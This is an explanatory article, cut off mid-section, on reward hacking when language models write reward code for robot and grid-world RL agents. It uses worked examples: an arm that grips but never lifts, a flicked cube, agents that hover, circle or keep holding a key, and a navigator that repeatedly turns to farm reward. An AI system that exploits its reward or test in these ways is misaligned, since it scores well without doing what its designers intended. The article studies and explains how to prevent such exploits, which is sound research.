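# Reward hacking of reward code written by language models

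## How language models write rewards, and what counts as exploiting one

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The reward is a number that a separate piece of code, the reward function, computes at every step from the state of the environment and the latest action. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns a high reward, or passes the test people use to grade it, without doing what the person who set the task wanted. Such a behaviour is called an *exploit*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

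*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. The paper's system, also named Eureka, has a language model write the reward function as code and revise it based on the training results. Many variants followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that re-implements 14 published methods, describes most of the field as variations on one cycle: propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate it, and revise the reward.

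### A robot arm and a cube

Suppose someone tells a simulated robot arm to lift a cube 10 centimetres off a table. At each step the policy receives the positions of the joints, the gripper and the cube, and it outputs motor commands. The simplest reward would pay 1 when the cube reaches the target height and 0 otherwise. But an arm that begins by moving at random will almost never grip a cube and raise it, so nearly every attempt earns zero and the training algorithm has nothing to work with. Designers therefore add intermediate payments that lead towards the goal, a practice known as shaping. A shaped reward for the cube could look like this:

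```
reach  = exp(-10 * distance(gripper, cube))   # rises to 1 at the cube
grasp  = 1 if both fingers touch the cube, else 0
lift   = 3 if the cube is 10 cm above the table, else 0
reward = reach + grasp + lift
```

Each of the three lines above the total is a reward term. Published rewards for this task have a similar structure. For example, *FOCUS* (2026), a robot-learning paper, lists an engineered reward for cube lifting with terms for reaching (weight 10), grasping (weight 8) and lifting (weight 15), as well as terms for the cube's height and its distance from a goal position.

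Training adjusts the policy π to raise its expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. Most work on generated rewards uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves a policy through many small updates.

### Eureka's loop

Eureka starts from a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the source code of the simulated environment, with any reward function removed. A script trims that code to the part that computes the robot's observations, which gives the language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) the names and types of the variables it may use. The prompt includes no template or example reward for a similar task, but it requires the generated code to return the value of each reward term separately, along with the total.

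GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some do not run, but because each is written independently, the chance that all of them are broken shrinks exponentially with their number. Ma and colleagues found at least one working candidate among the first 16 in every environment they tried.

PPO trains one policy on each working candidate, using the same settings throughout. These settings suit the human-written rewards, so if anything they put the generated ones at a disadvantage. Eureka then grades each trained policy with the benchmark's task score, F. For a robot opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the drawer has moved past a set distance and 0 otherwise; for the running humanoid, F is forward progress. In each round, Eureka selects the candidate whose policy has the highest F. It does not consider how much of its own reward each policy collected, and those totals could not be meaningfully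 compared because each candidate uses a different scale.

Reward functions from a single round can vary widely in quality. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran Eureka with eight candidates on a button-pressing task, all eight functions executed without error, but the best produced a policy with a 89% success rate and the worst produced one with 0%.

A score alone doesn't show why a reward worked, so Eureka adds what Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. This text lists each reward term's value at regular points in training, with its maximum, mean and minimum, alongside the success rate and the length of the episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task). After the numbers comes fixed advice to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and to rescale any term that is much larger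 than the others. In one humanoid run, the logged value of the velocity term climbed from 1.05 to above 200 while the posture term stayed near 3.3 throughout. GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little effect, rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The winning reward and its reflection go back into the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 new variants. Earlier rounds drop out of the conversation, but Eureka keeps the best reward found so far in case a later round fails to beat it. Each run has five iterations and produces 80 candidates, and Ma and colleagues made five independent runs per task. The final rewards outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks, often while correlating only weakly with the human ones. Reflection accounted for a good part of the gain. When the feedback contained only F, the average normalized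 score fell by 28.6% on the Isaac tasks, a set of nine standard simulated robots.

In this automatic loop, the language model receives only numbers about a trained policy, and no video. A humanoid that runs well and one that lurches along at the same speed can therefore produce very similar reflections, unless some term in the reward measures the difference.

### Reward, task score and intended behaviour

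Ma and colleagues state the problem that Eureka solves as a reward design problem. In compact form it is

R* ∈ argmax E[F(A(R))], with the maximum over all candidate rewards R.

In the expression, R is a reward function, and A is the training procedure, which takes R and returns a policy trained on it in the given environment. F grades that policy. The designer looks for the R whose trained policies get the highest expected grade. The reward a policy gets under R matters only through its effect on that grade.

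The distinction between reward and grade goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who called the grade *fitness* and borrowed the idea from evolution. Animals pursue food, water and novelty, but natural selection depends on how many offspring they leave. In one experiment, a simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions Singh and colleagues tried, the best one also penalized thirst. It did better than any reward based on the fitness events alone, which is the basic argument for shaping.

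The same experiment also produced an early example of the opposite result. Some of the reward functions gave so much reward for not being thirsty that the agents stayed hydrated but ate too little. These agents did what was rewarded, but their fitness was poor.

The task score F is also a formula that someone had to write, and it can differ from the intended behaviour, which is what the person who set the task wanted, including how the robot should go about it. In the cube example, a robot could exploit the generated reward by earning a high reward with a low task score, or exploit the task score by scoring well without behaving as intended.

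Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends as soon as the cube is 10 centimetres up, and let F be the share of test episodes in which that happens. The arm needs 20 steps to reach the cube and close its fingers. From then on, the reach and grasp terms together give 2 per step. If the arm lifts the cube over the next ten steps, it receives 2 on each of the first nine and 5 on the last, for a total of 23. If it grips the cube on the table for the remaining 180 steps, it receives 360. Discounting at γ = 0.99 from the moment of the grip changes the totals to about 22 and 167, so holding the cube on the table still scores higher. Good training will therefore produce an arm that holds the cube and never lifts it, with a high reward and an F of 0.

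Suppose the language model raises the lift reward from 3 to 500. Lifting now earns 520 and stalling earns 360, so the first exploit disappears. But the code doesn't require the cube to be in the gripper when it passes 10 centimetres. Suppose a careful lift reaches that height at step 30, while a quick flick of the gripper sends the cube past it at step 15. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 500 is worth 430 at step 15 and 370 at step 30. The careful lift collects reach and grasp rewards for fifteen more steps, but these recover at most 30 of the 60-point difference, so the flick earns more. F also gives the flick a full score because the cube reached the height, although anyone watching would say that the robot had thrown it.

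The stalling arm scores 0 on F, so Eureka discards its reward as soon as any other candidate produces a lift. The flicking arm scores as well as an arm that does the job properly, so F gives Eureka no basis for choosing between them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F "may not fully align with human intent", and in a separate experiment they replaced the automatic reflection with written comments from a person.

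### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It concerns a pair of reward functions, one of which serves as a proxy for the other. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under the rewards R₁ and R₂. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

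J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the cube example, let π be the policy that lifts the cube and π′ the policy that stalls. Moving from π to π′ raises the generated reward from 23 to 360 and lowers the success rate from 1 to 0. The definition also applies one level up, where F is the proxy and the true reward is the intended behaviour, if someone could write that behaviour down as a reward.

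A proxy reward can omit part of the true reward without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

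That safe case depends on limiting the robot to a few possible policies. If the robot may also randomize, almost no safe proxies remain. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the values of these mixtures cover the whole range from worst to best under each reward. Any policy π therefore has the same value as the mixture with some weight α under the first reward, and as the mixture with some weight β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture with the weight halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α = β for every policy,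 and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove in a different way that this conclusion also holds for policies without memory of past steps.

This makes hackability a poor way to sort generated rewards. A shaped reward counts as hackable if it reverses the true order of even two obscure policies, so nearly all shaped rewards must be hackable, including excellent ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking. Finally, their proofs assume finitely many states and actions, which is not true of a robot arm.

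Laidlaw and colleagues replied with a definition that adds a baseline. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref), where r is the true reward, π* the best policy for the proxy and π_ref the base policy, and notes that the condition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition suits a task such as driving, where ordinary human driving provides the baseline, but it fits the cube task badly because an arm that trains from scratch starts with a policy that lifts nothing and scores 0. No later policy can score lower, so the stalling arm would not count as a hack.

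Both definitions describe reward functions, but an exploit is a behavior of a particular trained policy. Researchers have to examine that policy to show that an exploit occurred.

### Failures that resemble exploits

A generated reward can also fail in duller ways, and a low success rate alone does not separate them from an exploit.

Code that crashes is the easiest failure to recognize, because it leaves an error message and no trained policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, ran each new function and returned any error to the language model, which reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. Code that runs but misrepresents the environment is harder to spot. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found generated rewards for small grid worlds that mixed up the numbers for the agent's actions, so that a bonus could go to the wrong move. Triggering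 each reward term by hand can expose such mistakes by showing which event sets it off. When the prompt spelled out every action and variable, all the generated functions in their comparison passed automatic checks for these mistakes.

A policy that exploits its reward function fails at the task, or does something else, but still receives a lot of reward, whereas a policy whose reward is too weak to learn from fails and receives almost none. Wang and colleagues used this difference to write a rule for short trial training runs. Success below 20% with a mean reward above 0.5 triggers a warning of possible hacking, while success below 10% with a mean reward below 0.1 suggests weak shaping. One reward function that fits the first pattern gave 0.02 for every step forward in a world where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent walked in circles, collected plenty of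 reward and succeeded about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and "not proof of reward hacking", and their data support that caution. In a small test with three random seeds, switching off the hacking detector raised success on another grid task from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had prompted needless rewrites. Early in training, an agent that has learned to pick up the key but not yet to use it looks just like one that has settled for the key bonus. More training distinguishes them, because the learning agent's success rate later rises.

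A more direct test is to check whether the reward function scores recorded successes above recorded failures. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) accepts a revised reward for training only if successful runs mostly earn more per step than failed ones. It compares averages because an episode often ends on success, which gives failed runs more time to accumulate reward. But training maximizes the total, so a reward can pass this test and still favor failure. If the cube began each episode already in the gripper, the original reward would pass, because it would give a ten-step lift 2.3 per step and a 200-step stall 2.0, but the stall would earn 400 in total and the lift 23.

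Policies that succeed unsafely are the hardest to classify. Xie and colleagues mention a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door instead of the handle, which risks damaging the furniture and the robot. In a more serious example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

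Two measurements help distinguish exploits from harmful side effects. The first is an independent check of the outcome, such as whether the cube ends up in the gripper at the right height. The flicked cube fails this check, and a cube lifted in a crushing grip passes. The second is to forbid the harmful behaviour, for example by capping the force, and train or test again. If the score stays high, the harm was a side effect that neither the reward nor F counted. If the score drops sharply, the policy was using the force to get its score, and the case is an exploit. Some cases will still be disputed, because the intended behaviour includes how the robot does the task, and people seldom specify that fully before they have watched a robot get it wrong.

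## Rewards for being near, facing or holding something

The arm that grips the cube and never lifts it exploits a common fault in shaped rewards. The policy receives reward on every step for something that helps with the task, such as being close to an object, facing it or holding it. If the episode ends when the policy succeeds, this reward ends too. The policy then loses future reward by finishing, and if that reward is large enough, the policy with the highest return never finishes.

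### What hovering is worth

Suppose a reward pays b for every step on which the gripper is near the object. A policy that hovers there forever collects

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

If an agent receives a reward of b = 0.1 for every step it stays near the target, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99, hovering there indefinitely earns a discounted total of 10. That is twice a bonus of 5 for finishing the task and ending the episode, even though the reward for each step is a fiftieth of the bonus.

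The same condition is easier to use when stated for a single step. A policy that could finish now for a bonus B, but waits one step, receives b + γB instead of B. Waiting therefore gives a higher return whenever b is greater than (1 − γ)B. For a bonus of 5, the limit on b is 0.05 per step at γ = 0.99 and only 0.005 at γ = 0.999. Designers choose a γ close to 1 when a task needs planning over many steps, so the tasks that most need shaping also have the lowest limits on per-step reward.

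Real episodes have a time limit. With n steps left, hovering earns b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which exceeds the bonus of 5 after 69 steps. The same reward could therefore work well in an environment that allows 50 steps and fail in one that allows 200. A time limit also allows a third strategy, which is to hover until the last moment and then finish, collecting both the hovering reward and the bonus. A policy can do this reliably only if it can tell how much time is left.

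The fault also depends on how episodes end. If the episode continues after success and the gripper stays near the object, the robot keeps receiving the closeness reward and loses nothing by finishing. Subtracting 1 from a closeness term that runs from 0 to 1 also removes the incentive to delay, because hovering then yields at most 0 per step. But if the robot can end the episode by failing, for example by knocking the cube off the table, the shifted term rewards it for failing quickly. In episodes of fixed length, the subtraction makes no difference because it lowers every policy's total by the same amount. A language model therefore needs the rule for ending an episode to judge whether a closeness term is safe, and the trimmed code that Eureka supplies may not include that rule.

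### Walking in circles and holding a key

The agent that walked in circles for a reward of 0.02 per forward step was training in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where the goal is a green square behind a locked door. According to the environment's official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for reaching the square and 0 for failing.

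Wang and colleagues do not report the maximum number of steps for their runs. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives it as 640 for this grid and calculates that a direct 18-step route earns 0.9747. *StructRL* (2026) uses 360 steps for the 6×6 version. Both figures equal ten steps per square of the grid, so 640 is very likely the default.

At 0.02 per step, 640 steps forward give a total reward of 12.8, about thirteen times the reward for the direct route. An agent could collect all of it only if the code rewarded choosing the forward action whether or not the agent moved. It could then push against a wall for the whole episode. If the code rewarded only real movement, the agent would also have to turn. Walking round a two-by-two block of squares takes one turn for every step forward, which halves the total to 6.4, still far more than the maximum reward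 for reaching the goal.

Discounting narrows the gap considerably. Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, which makes an endless run of forward steps worth 2.0. The tight circle is worth about 1.0, and a longer loop with three steps forward for each turn is worth about 1.5. On the direct route, the goal reward is worth about 0.8, and the forward steps add at most 0.3. The direct route is therefore worth almost the same as a tight circle, and only the wider loops are clearly worth more.

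The agent also has to find the goal before training can reinforce reaching it. Without any shaping, agents in the same study succeeded only 2.3% of the time. The reward for walking, by contrast, arrives within the first few steps of the first episode, so training has already made the agent good at walking in circles by the time it reaches the green square, if it ever does.

The appendix to the same paper prints another generated reward for DoorKey-8×8, this time with a payment for holding the key. The prompt template had asked for one-time bonuses and told the model to keep a record so that the code paid each of them only once. The function did so for picking up the key (0.2) and opening the door (0.25). It then added a third payment, which in shortened form reads:

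```
if key_picked_up and not door_opened and "key" in carrying:
    shaped_reward += 0.01      # on every step
```

The reward for holding the key could total as much as 6.4 over 640 steps. The function also subtracted 0.02 per step during the last fifth of the episode, which lowers the total to about 3.8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, holding the key is worth about 1.0, and the late penalty has little effect because it is more than 500 steps away.

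An agent that opens the door earns 0.25 but stops receiving the recurring reward, which could be worth up to 1.0. If the agent has never reached the goal, training therefore favours keeping the door shut. Once it can walk from the door to the goal in a few steps, opening the door is worth nearly 1.2. The recurring reward therefore does most harm early in training, when the agent still needs to find out what lies behind the door. In a short trial run, the function produced a success rate of 29%. Later revision removed the recurring reward and made other changes, and the final policy reached 99%.

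### Paying for the means

Rewarding an agent for holding the key treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies how much damage this can do. It distinguishes a state's reward, which is how good it is to be there, from its value, which is how much reward a good policy is expected to collect from there on. A state just short of the goal has a high value even if being there is worth nothing in itself. A designer who wants to guide an agent will be tempted to reward such states.

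The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking the agent to an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on needs 102 steps on average for a full round and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer changes the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to +5 because the path to the goal runs through it. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while going round earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The best policy is now to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve. A reward of +1 there, one hundredth of the reward for the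 goal, would have been enough to make staying the best policy.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the example. However small the fixed share of value mixed into the reward, the policy that maximizes the mixture is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They attribute this to two conditions: the agent cannot visit the most rewarding state often, and it can remain in a high-value state that gives little or no reward. A task that ends on success meets the first condition because each episode allows only one visit to the goal. It meets the second if the agent can, for example, hover over a cube or stand at a locked door with the key.

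The pattern is much older than generated rewards. In a 1998 simulation, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a cyclist for moving closer to a destination, and it learned to ride around the destination without arriving. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its reward, learned from human feedback, was also high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals for this reason, and advise designers not to use the reward to tell an agent how to do its task.

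Following that advice strictly means giving up shaping, and with it most of the progress on tasks such as DoorKey. Singh and colleagues' thirst experiment also showed that rewarding a means can produce a fitter agent than rewarding the end alone. The theorem covers one small environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real rewards, so it doesn't show that every shaped reward is dangerous. The practical problem is how to reward a useful step without giving the agent a reason to keep repeating it or to stay there for good.

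### An agent that kept turning to face its goal

A reward for facing something can fail even when it rewards only improvement. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the place where a photograph was taken and stop there. They started from a reward designed by Al-Halah and colleagues. With Yadav and colleagues' weights, the agent received 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal, and another 5 if it was then facing within 25 degrees of it. It lost 0.01 for each step. It also received a reward for every reduction in its distance to the goal and, only within the one-metre radius, for every reduction in the angle between its heading and the goal.

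The trained agent never ended the episode. It entered the radius looking away from the goal, turned towards it and collected the angle reward. Then it left the radius, turned away from the goal without losing reward, and entered again.

The angle term gives one unit of reward per radian, so a half turn adds 3.14, and four half turns add more than the 10 available for a perfect stop. Even if each round took 20 steps, the penalty for those steps would total only 0.8, and the 1,000-step limit left time for dozens of rounds.

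The distance term also rewarded improvement, but it did not have this flaw. When the agent walked away from the goal, the term subtracted as much reward as it had added on the way in, so going back and forth earned nothing. The angle term switched off at the edge of the radius, so the agent lost no reward when it turned back outside it.

People wrote this reward, and the case is from 2023. The faulty generated functions described by Wang and colleagues reward walking and holding a key, so they are not examples of an orientation exploit. But generated code would have the same flaw if it rewarded turning towards an object only when the robot was close to it.

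### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that there is a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential. For a step from state s to state s′, add the payment

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. Whatever Φ is, a policy that was optimal before the change remains optimal after it.

The proof is mostly a matter of adding up the payments. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total is

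Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The value of Φ at every state in between appears twice, added for the step that enters the state and subtracted for the step that leaves it, so these terms cancel and only those for the start and the end remain. The designer sets Φ to 0 wherever an episode can end, or lets the episode run forever so that γᵀ shrinks to 0, which makes the total −Φ(s₀) for every policy. All policies that begin in the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

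If the agent leaves a state s and returns to it k steps later, the total shaping reward for the loop is γᵏΦ(s) − Φ(s). Without discounting this is exactly 0, so the agent gains nothing by circling. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 2, the agent loses about 0.19 in a ten-step loop and 0.02 for each step it stands still. If Φ is negative, loops and standing still add a little reward instead, but the total over the whole episode is still the same for every policy.

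In the cube example, suppose Φ is the sum of the reach and grasp terms, which is 2 once the arm has gripped the cube, and the lift reward stays at 3. From the grip onward, holding the cube on the table now earns −2 in total, and lifting it over ten steps earns about 0.7. These totals exclude the rewards both policies earned earlier for approaching and gripping. The difference of 2.7 is exactly the discounted lift reward.

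Potential-based shaping is also an exception to the finding that nearly all shaped rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. It shifts every policy's return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Potential-based shaping also avoids the problem with means and ends. In Marklund and colleagues' example, adding a state's value to the reward makes the worst policy look best. Using the same value as the potential Φ would do no harm, because the agent would gain it on entering the state and lose it on leaving. Marklund and colleagues cite related work by Knox and colleagues (2024), who rewarded each action according to how it compared with the best available one. The exact comparison preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained on a learned approximation of it did poorly in several episodic tasks. Errors in such an approximation do not necessarily cancel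 when the agent returns to a state it has left.

Yadav and colleagues repaired their angle term in this way. They defined the angle as π outside the radius and as the true angle inside it, and rewarded every reduction. An agent that enters the radius and turns to face the goal now gains the difference as reward, but leaving sets the angle back to π and the agent loses everything it gained by turning. Their formula omits the discount factor γ, so the gains and losses cancel exactly only before discounting, but this is enough to make the round trip worthless.

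With the original reward, Yadav and colleagues' largest agent began to exploit the angle term after about 300 million training steps. Its training reward rose sharply while its success rate fell. At its best, the agent succeeded in 76.5% of test episodes, compared with 82.0% with the repaired reward. On a measure that also counts how direct the route was, it scored 44.1% with the original reward and 58.7% with the repaired one. These figures probably understate the damage, because they come from each run's most successful point, which can be before the success rate collapses.

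A weaker agent in the same study had a success rate of 60.6% with the original reward and 59.9% with the repaired one, although its routes became more direct. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it appears only when agents train at a large enough scale. If so, a reward that has worked for one agent can fail when a stronger agent trains on it for longer.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping keeps the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward contains mistakes. With the lift reward of 500, the flick had a 60-point advantage over the careful lift, which the reach and grasp rewards cut by up to half. Potential-based shaping removes those rewards and so restores the full 60-point advantage. The flick remains the best policy because the original reward never required the cube to be in the gripper.

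The theorem concerns which policy is best and does not guarantee that PPO will find it. A poorly chosen potential can cause exploration to get stuck. The theorem also covers only reward terms in the required form. Wang and colleagues note that the language model does not construct a potential when it writes a reward, that its functions omit the discount correction, and that some add other kinds of penalties. They therefore use the theorem to explain why some generated bonuses work well, but do not claim it as a guarantee.

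### One-time bonuses, gates and progress functions

A one-time bonus is the simplest alternative, and generated code often uses it. The function records each milestone the agent reaches and gives the bonus only the first time. Wang and colleagues show that this comes close to potential-based shaping if the record counts as part of the state. The potential is then the sum of the bonuses for all milestones reached so far, and each new milestone raises it by the size of its bonus. Because a milestone stays reached, the agent cannot collect its bonus twice. In the key-holding function, the two one-time bonuses add up to 0.45, well below the reward for a quick solution. Code can extend the idea to gradual progress by rewarding the agent only when it gets further than it has been before in the episode.

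An agent keeps a milestone bonus even if it then undoes its work. A robot can lift a cube, collect the bonus and drop the cube, whereas shaping based on a potential that rises with the cube's height would give a negative reward for the drop. A milestone can also lie off the best route. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents without shaping did better than those with generated or hand-written rewards on FourRooms, a navigation task. They succeeded 27.2% of the time, against 19.9% with a first-draft generated reward and 17.7% with a hand-written one. The paper does not establish why, but the result shows that shaping can lower performance even when a person writes it.

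A gate makes one reward term depend on an earlier step. In the cube example, the code could reward lifting only while both fingers touch the cube, so the flick would no longer earn that reward. For a box that needs two hands, it could require contact from both. Gates prevent an agent from collecting a later reward by accident or by a shortcut, but they don't prevent hovering and can make it worse. The reward for holding the key was already gated, since the agent had to have picked up the key and not yet opened the door. Because of the second condition, the agent lost this reward when it opened the door. A staged reward is safer if each stage gives at least as much reward per step as the one before, although the agent can still lose future reward by completing the final step if that ends the episode.

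The table compares these designs for the arm, with a lift reward of 3 and γ = 0.99. The totals include only the rewards the arm collects from the moment of the grip onward.

| How the code pays for reaching and gripping | Hold the cube on the table for 180 steps | Lift it in ten steps | Does a flick earn the lift reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every step | 167 | 22 | Yes |
| On every step, with the lift reward gated on the grip | 167 | 22 | No |
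| Once for each | 0 | 2.7 | Yes |
| As a change in potential | −2 | 0.7 | Yes |

The gate solves a different problem from the last two designs, so a careful designer would combine them, gating the lift reward and using one-time bonuses or a potential to reward the steps that lead up to it.

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) describes ProgressCounts, a system in which the language model does not set the agent's reward. The model writes only a function that measures progress on each part of a task, such as the distance between a hand and a cup's handle, and states whether the number should rise or fall. Fixed code divides the range of progress into bins and counts how often the agent has visited each one during training. It then adds a small bonus to the task's own success reward, proportional to 1/√n for the nth visit to a bin.

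This bonus fades if the agent keeps returning to the same stage. With the weight of 0.001 that Sarukkai and colleagues used, the first visit to a bin earns about 0.001 and the ten-thousandth about 0.00001. Hovering near an object may add reward at first, but the bonus for it shrinks, while a stage that the agent has rarely reached still earns nearly the full amount. The method relies on the bonus becoming too small to matter and, unlike potential-based shaping, does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same throughout training.

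On a benchmark of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, ProgressCounts reached an average success rate of 0.59. When Sarukkai and colleagues instead used the sum of the progress measures directly as the reward on every step, the average fell to 0.45. The largest drops were in a few tasks, including handling a kettle, where success fell from 0.83 to 0, and a bottle cap task, where it fell from 0.94 to 0.04. On some others, including closing a door outward and one of the catching tasks, the direct reward did slightly better. ProgressCounts needed only four candidate functions per task, compared with 80 for Eureka, which scored 4% lower.

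These results support the design, but they do not show that hovering caused the difference. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of scaling and weighting terms in a dense reward, and they do not report what the failed policies did. The figures for rewarding progress directly also come from a single training run per task, compared with five for ProgressCounts. The researchers also did not test the progress function as a potential, which would have separated the benefit of having the model write less code from the benefit of counting visits.

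A progress function can still be wrong. Sarukkai and colleagues normally gave the model a few helper functions for measuring distance and rotation. Without them, the model mixed the object's speed into its measure of progress for a catching task, and success dropped from 0.76 to 0. When they let the model choose the bins, it misjudged the range of several quantities in a task with a cup, and success dropped from 0.97 to 0. Both errors made training fail outright, so they were visible in the low scores. A mistake in the task's own success reward is harder to notice, because the counting method adds its bonus on top of that reward, and a robot that earns the success reward by throwing the cube will keep throwing it.

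## Rewards that read variables only the simulator knows

The rewards for the cube depend on its exact height and on whether both fingers touch it. A simulator has these values at every step because it needs them to compute the next one. A real robot would have to estimate them from cameras and touch sensors. A *privileged variable* is a quantity that the simulator has exact values for but that the policy, or a real robot, cannot observe.

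Generated rewards are full of such variables, partly because the prompts ask for them. Eureka's prompt tells the language model to use "useful variables from the environment" and forbids any other input. Zeng and Xu (2023), in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, gave a model a list of sensor readings and simulator functions and asked which of them mattered at each step of a task. For pushing a pair of scissors to a target position, the model wrote a reward that in shortened form reads:

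```
distance_to_target = norm(obs['ee_pose'][:3] - obs['target_object_pos'])
distance_to_goal   = norm(obs['target_object_pos'] - env.goal_pos)

reach_reward    = -0.5 * distance_to_target
push_reward     = -2.0 * distance_to_goal
maintain_reward = 5.0 if distance_to_goal < 0.05 else 0
```

Here `ee_pose` is the position of the gripper, the target object is the scissors, and distances are in metres. Another line calls the simulator's collision check and subtracts 10 if the robot has hit something. In the same study, the generated reward for lifting a cube uses the simulator to check whether the gripper is touching the cube and adds 5 if it is.

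Exact values are also useful for tasks that depend on quantities a camera shows poorly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives contact force and speed as examples.

### Why reading them is not an exploit

The reward is computed only during training, not when the finished robot runs the policy. It can therefore use the exact contact force even if the robot will have no force sensor.

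Human designers also write rewards that read simulator variables. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the two-handed tasks on which Eureka was later tested. Its reward for stacking blocks adds up exact distances between hands, blocks and goals. The policy's 428 inputs in that task also include the exact positions of both blocks, which are privileged information only by comparison with what a real robot would have. Using them may make the policy hard to move to real hardware, but that is a different problem from reward hacking.

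A generated reward can even read the same variable as the benchmark's test. For the robot that opens a cabinet, F is 1 once the drawer has moved past 0.39. One of the rewards that Ma and colleagues print contains the term exp(20 × drawer opening), which is 1 for a closed drawer and about 2,400 at the test's threshold. Neither of the other two terms exceeds 1. Almost all the reward therefore comes from a privileged variable, but the policy can raise that variable only by doing the task, which is to open the drawer.

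Rewards that read simulator variables cause problems when something other than the intended behaviour can change the variable, when the reward contains the benchmark's own success test, when faulty physics allows impossible values, or when the policy cannot observe what the reward depends on. These problems have different causes and remedies, and the evidence that they occur in generated code is stronger for some than for others.

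### A variable that moves without the task

The best-known example comes from a reward that people wrote. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Their reward gave 0.125 per step for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The code counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that only a brick in the gripper could be that high.

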